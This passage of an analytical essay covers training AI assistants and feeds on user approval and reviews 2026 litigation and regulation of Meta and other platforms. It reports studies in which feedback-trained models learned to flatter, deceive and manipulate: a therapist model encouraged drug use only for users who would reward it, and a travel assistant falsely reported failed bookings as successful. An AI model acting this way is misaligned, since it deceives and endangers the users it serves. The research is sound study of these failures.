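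Users' approval also helped the update pass its launch review. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and saw good results in their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". When a company uses the same kind of signal to train a model and to decide whether to release it, the launch test is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to win approval in the wrong way. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

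In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but not if the assistant gradually made someone more dependent on its approval, because her satisfaction could keep rising, as the gardener's watch time did under policy Y.

### Training on users' reactions

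Training a model to win approval sometimes rewards behaviour that is merely silly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained to earn "love" reactions. People often give these at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. After training, the share of the model's messages that said "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one example it said goodbye on every turn. The researchers suggest maximizing predicted love only among replies that also score well for helpfulness.

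In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found much worse behaviour in simulations. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The models being trained had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of the test situations. After a few rounds of training, a model acting as a therapist encouraged users to take drugs if they would reward it for agreeing. A model acting as a travel assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors and disliked hearing about them.

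The model learned harmful behaviour even when only 2% of the simulated therapy patients would reward harmful encouragement. It recognized these patients from hints in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference from the original model. An average approval score would not reveal the problem either, since 98% of users received sensible advice.

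Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data usually helped, but it made the travel assistant subtler. The assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how often real users would reward it. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough, and the 2% result supports this. OpenAI's experience suggests that ratings from real users can push a model in a similar direction, though the behaviour it reported was less extreme.

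### Whether people approve of harmful replies

The best evidence from real conversations is mixed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that might lead people to form false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the assistant or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

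The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when the conversation showed signs that the user had already acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own. These users often expressed regret, for instance about sending a message the assistant had drafted that didn't sound like them. But the share stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

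These figures don't show that the risky behaviour caused the approval, because people choose whether to rate a conversation and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that predicts human preferences, of the kind developers use as a reward. They gave it up to 32 candidate replies to each of 360 difficult prompts and had it choose the best. Choosing from more candidates barely changed the rate of harmful replies. The preference model was therefore less biased than users' raw ratings, but it did little to prevent harmful replies.

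Experiments that assign people to different assistants give better evidence about cause. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

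More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings of quality rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell for sycophantic ones, though the drop was somewhat smaller in some conflicts about personal relationships. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested four versions of an assistant, two of them sycophantic. The ordinary version scored highest, averaging 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, while a version instructed to be objective averaged 3.76 and 3.73.

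These results suggest that training on approval would tend to produce an assistant that agrees a little too readily, since people mark down obvious flattery. This mild sycophancy is harder to detect than the behaviour OpenAI withdrew, and counting messages may not reveal it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people exchanged about as many messages with the objective assistant (3.57 per discussion) as with the most sycophantic one (3.28).

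The regret in the Claude conversations is a reason to ask for ratings later. A developer could ask a random sample of users, a week afterwards, whether they sent the message the assistant drafted and whether they are glad they did. This would catch mistakes that people come to recognize, but not false beliefs they still hold. Where the developer can check the outcome directly, the user's opinion isn't needed. For example, a travel assistant rewarded only when the airline has issued a ticket gains nothing by falsely telling the user that the booking went through.

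## What the change costs a platform and what the law asks

A company may know how to build a better objective and still decide that it can't afford one. Meta earns nearly all of its money from advertising, and young people's attention is "the inventory it sells", according to the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026). A feed's revenue is roughly

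revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

If a new ranking cuts time spent on a platform by 5% and nothing else changes, revenue falls by 5%. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). At that rate, losing 1% of that revenue would cost the company about $2.4 billion a year. The cost of a gentler feed might be lower, because advertisers may pay less to reach someone who is half asleep. A company could also make up the loss by showing more ads per minute, but that would make the feed worse in another way.

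### Changing alone

A company that changes its objective while its rivals keep theirs may also lose users to them. Suppose a gentler feed costs a company 3 units of revenue because people spend less time on social media, and 7 more if a rival keeps its old ranking and attracts some of the company's users. The table shows the effect on one company's revenue.

| | Rival keeps its ranking | Rival changes too |
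|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its ranking | 0 | +7 |
| Company changes | −10 | −3 |

Each company does better by keeping its ranking, whatever the other does, and both are content if neither changes. If a company with the old ranking expects to pay 5 in damages and fines, the top row becomes −5 and +2. Each company still does better by keeping its ranking, but both would rather change together, at −3 each, than stay as they are, at −5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Platformer describes Meta's position towards YouTube and TikTok.

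After settling a case with most US states in August 2026, Meta made a similar argument in its *Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube to Join Us in Supporting Teens* (2026), saying that teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta has a commercial interest in this argument, since it would not bear the cost alone if its competitors were also restricted, as Rossini (2026) points out in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*. But the claim is plausible, because when people left Instagram in the 2020 experiment, they spent all of the time they saved on other apps. A gentler ranking would probably drive away fewer people than a ban or a time limit, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many.

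The settlement gives the states a strong financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. According to PPC Land, Meta will pay the states about $5 billion more only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent time limits and the most profitable of them make comparable payments.

### Whether a better feed pays for itself

Optimists reply that people will remain users for longer if they value the feed. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new ranking cuts minutes per user by 5% but leaves the platform with 2% more users after one year than it would otherwise have had, and about 4% more after two, with the gain continuing to compound at 2% a year.

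| Year | Users | Minutes per user | Revenue | Cumulative gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0% | −5% | −3.1% | −3.1 |
| 2 | +4.0% | −5% | −1.2% | −4.3 |
| 3 | +6.1% | −5% | +0.8% | −3.5 |
| 4 | +8.2% | −5% | +2.8% | −0.7 |
| 5 | +10.4% | −5% | +4.9% | +4.2 |

The last column is a percentage of one year's revenue. The change doesn't pay for itself until the fifth year, and a team judged on annual results would have abandoned it long before then.

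The long-run tests at YouTube and Facebook show that some changes eventually make up for their early losses, but the tests mostly concern clickbait and tabloid-style videos, which disappoint people quickly. Published gains in retention, such as Pinterest's 0.1%, are far smaller than 2% a year. A gain of 0.1% could offset the loss from a change that barely reduces viewing time, as several survey-based rankings did, but not from one that reduces it by 5%. And if people return out of habit, a feed that weakens the habit may never recover the lost revenue.

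YouTube and Facebook could test the argument properly because they have enough users and have run long holdout experiments before. They would need to run one for several years and compare revenue per person originally assigned to each group, including those who had left. The trial would be cheapest on a subscription service, where a subscriber pays the same for ten hours a month as for thirty. But such a service has less reason to take up too much of its customers' time, so its results might not apply to one that sells ads.

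### Where the law stands

Lawsuits and regulation make it more expensive for a platform to keep the old objective. How much they change that objective depends on what they penalize. The main cases and laws stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Case or law | Status | What it asks about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Decided at trial, under appeal | Nothing directly; it awards damages for negligent design |
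| Multistate case against Meta | Settled, with a final consent judgment | Teenagers can choose a feed without personalized ranking |
| European Commission on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding | It names personalized recommendation as one of four addictive features |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care law | Passed, with a 12-month transition | Users can choose a default feed without personalized recommendations |

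#### The Los Angeles verdict

On March 25, 2026, a jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had negligently designed their products in ways that contributed to a girl's mental health problems. Rossini puts the damages at $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

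The verdict doesn't require either company to change its ranking. Its influence comes from the thousands of similar claims still pending. A thousand awards of the same size would cost Meta $4.2 billion. But a jury that finds a whole design negligent doesn't tell engineers which part to fix, so a cautious company might remove autoplay and leave its ranking score unchanged.

New Mexico won a larger case. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta in March. In August a court ordered the company to pay $567 million more and to limit under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month. Meta is challenging both judgments.

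#### The multistate settlement

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children, misled the public about the harm and illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It ended eight days later, when the judge entered a consent judgment, a court-enforceable settlement. PPC Land calculates that Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over about ten years. Meta denies liability.

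Most of the terms concern time and the interface. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and fewer notifications, and only a parent can loosen the time limits. Two other terms come closer to the ranking:

- Meta must let teenagers make a chronological feed of accounts they follow their default. It must offer them the choice soon after it identifies a new teen account and every 90 days after that, unless they turn the reminders off, and it may not preselect either answer.
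- Meta must continue to interrupt repeated exposure to posts that are acceptable one at a time but may be harmful in volume, such as posts about weight and fitness.

The second term restricts the ranking, but PPC Land's account of the judgment mentions no rule about what the personalized feed should maximize. Meta gains nothing from keeping a teenager past the two-hour limit, but it still gains if one who now spends 70 minutes a day spends 110. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit. A system tuned for total viewing time could therefore learn to recommend more of them, even though Meta isn't allowed to suggest them when a teenager reaches the limit.

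The Center for Digital Democracy welcomes the new protections but complains that the settlement doesn't change the business model, and estimates that the payments come to about ten days of Meta's profit each year. Rossini replies in effect that the design terms matter more than the money, because changing a default means users don't have to find a setting and turn it on. Very few users turned on Meta's opt-in setting for hiding like counts, which supports her argument. But changing the interface doesn't remove the incentive to lengthen sessions. If turning off autoplay makes a feed less compelling, engineers who are still rewarded for watch time can make up the difference by selecting more compelling videos.

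#### Europe

On July 10, 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram break the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. It objected to their infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendation algorithms, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

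This case could change the recommender's objective more than the others could, because it treats the recommender as part of the addictive design for adults as well as children. But a preliminary finding imposes no fine, and Meta can still respond. The specific demand that Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU* is to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, which a company could do without changing any weights in its ranking score.

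#### Australia

Australia's government published its plan, *My Feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), in September 2026. Under the plan, platforms would have to notify new and existing users over 16 and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalized recommendations. A separate duty would protect under-18s from addictive features. Parliament passed the law on November 25, after the government agreed with the Greens to raise the maximum penalty to 5% of global revenue and give users a right to sue (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*; So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Companies have a 12-month transition, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026).

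Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, in which people got the algorithm only if they asked for it. The difference between opt-in and opt-out will be small if the notification makes everyone choose, and large if users can swipe it away and keep the algorithm. Either way, users can choose only between personalized recommendations and none, which doesn't help someone who wants a feed ranked by what she finds worthwhile. Tests of chronological feeds have not found that they improve wellbeing.

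One reason American cases in particular concentrate on features is that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The states therefore sued over Meta's own design and its statements to the public. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 does not bar claims of this kind. A plaintiff can easily describe autoplay without mentioning any post, but a claim that a ranking score harmed someone by choosing the wrong posts comes much closer to blaming the platform for the content of those posts.

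### What the internal documents show

According to TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits*, documents from the Los Angeles and New Mexico cases show that Meta made a concerted effort to increase the time teenagers spent on its apps, including during school and on secondary accounts they hid from their parents.

These documents describe company goals, not the ranking formula. A company could try to increase teenage use by improving messaging or signing up new users. But a goal of more minutes would still influence which weights engineers kept.

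Work on wellbeing competed for resources at Meta. In 2019, David Ginsberg, an executive there, asked Mark Zuckerberg for 24 engineers, researchers and other staff to study and reduce loneliness and compulsive use. A week later, another executive told Ginsberg that the project was "not funded", according to The New York Times' *How Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta Failed Children on Safety*. One refusal doesn't prove that the company did nothing about the problem, and the states suing Meta had an incentive to select the most damaging emails. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend the company's record in court when the case settled, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Rossini regrets that much of the evidence will now stay out of public view.

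### Whether the science supports the cases

The best experiments on leaving social media or changing its ranking mostly find small average effects or none, as Meta's defenders can point out. But an average can hide serious harm to a few people, so these results don't show that the Los Angeles jury was wrong about one girl. Her case is also too narrow to show that most teenagers are worse off. The states' claim that Meta misled the public is a separate question, because a company can conceal a risk whatever the size of the average effect.

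Evidence for the remedies is uneven. Instagram's own study found that hiding like counts had no effect on general wellbeing. A night-time block has a better chance of helping people sleep than the Chinese platform's reminders did, because the ranking system can't learn to show the block more often. The settlement applies only in participating states, so researchers could compare teenagers there with those in Florida, which had not joined as of August, before and after the changes. They would need data from Meta. The company has promised to set up an independent research foundation, but PPC Land found no mention of it in the signed agreement.

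Larry Magid, a safety advocate who sits on two of Meta's advisory councils, used to compare social media to chocolate, which is harmful only in excess. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), he says algorithms have undermined the comparison because they keep refilling the box. Yet when he switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, he found it boring and switched back. He would prefer less aggressive recommendations that give more weight to the friends and interests people have chosen. Meta pays his organization for its council work, but his experience is consistent with the low take-up of chronological feeds elsewhere.

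### Free expression

The United States and Australia's opposition both warned that the Australian law would lead to censorship of lawful speech. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called it a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028 (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). The government replies that it is giving control to people, not to itself. That is a good answer for the choice of feed, which removes no posts and which each user can reverse. It is less convincing for the duties to protect people from harmful material, because a company facing a fine of 5% of its revenue may remove lawful posts to be safe.

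In the United States, the dispute is also about whether a ranking is speech. Meta sued California in November 2025 over the state's restrictions on personalized feeds (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). According to PPC Land, a federal judge in a dispute over a California law ruled in August 2026 that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech.

Ranking posts only by predicted clicks looks less like editorial judgment than promoting posts the company considers valuable. A company that adopted a welfare objective might therefore have a stronger free-expression claim than one that ranked by engagement alone. A law requiring a welfare objective would be harder to defend than one that lets users switch how their feeds are ranked, because the government would be deciding what is good for every user and ordering their feeds accordingly.
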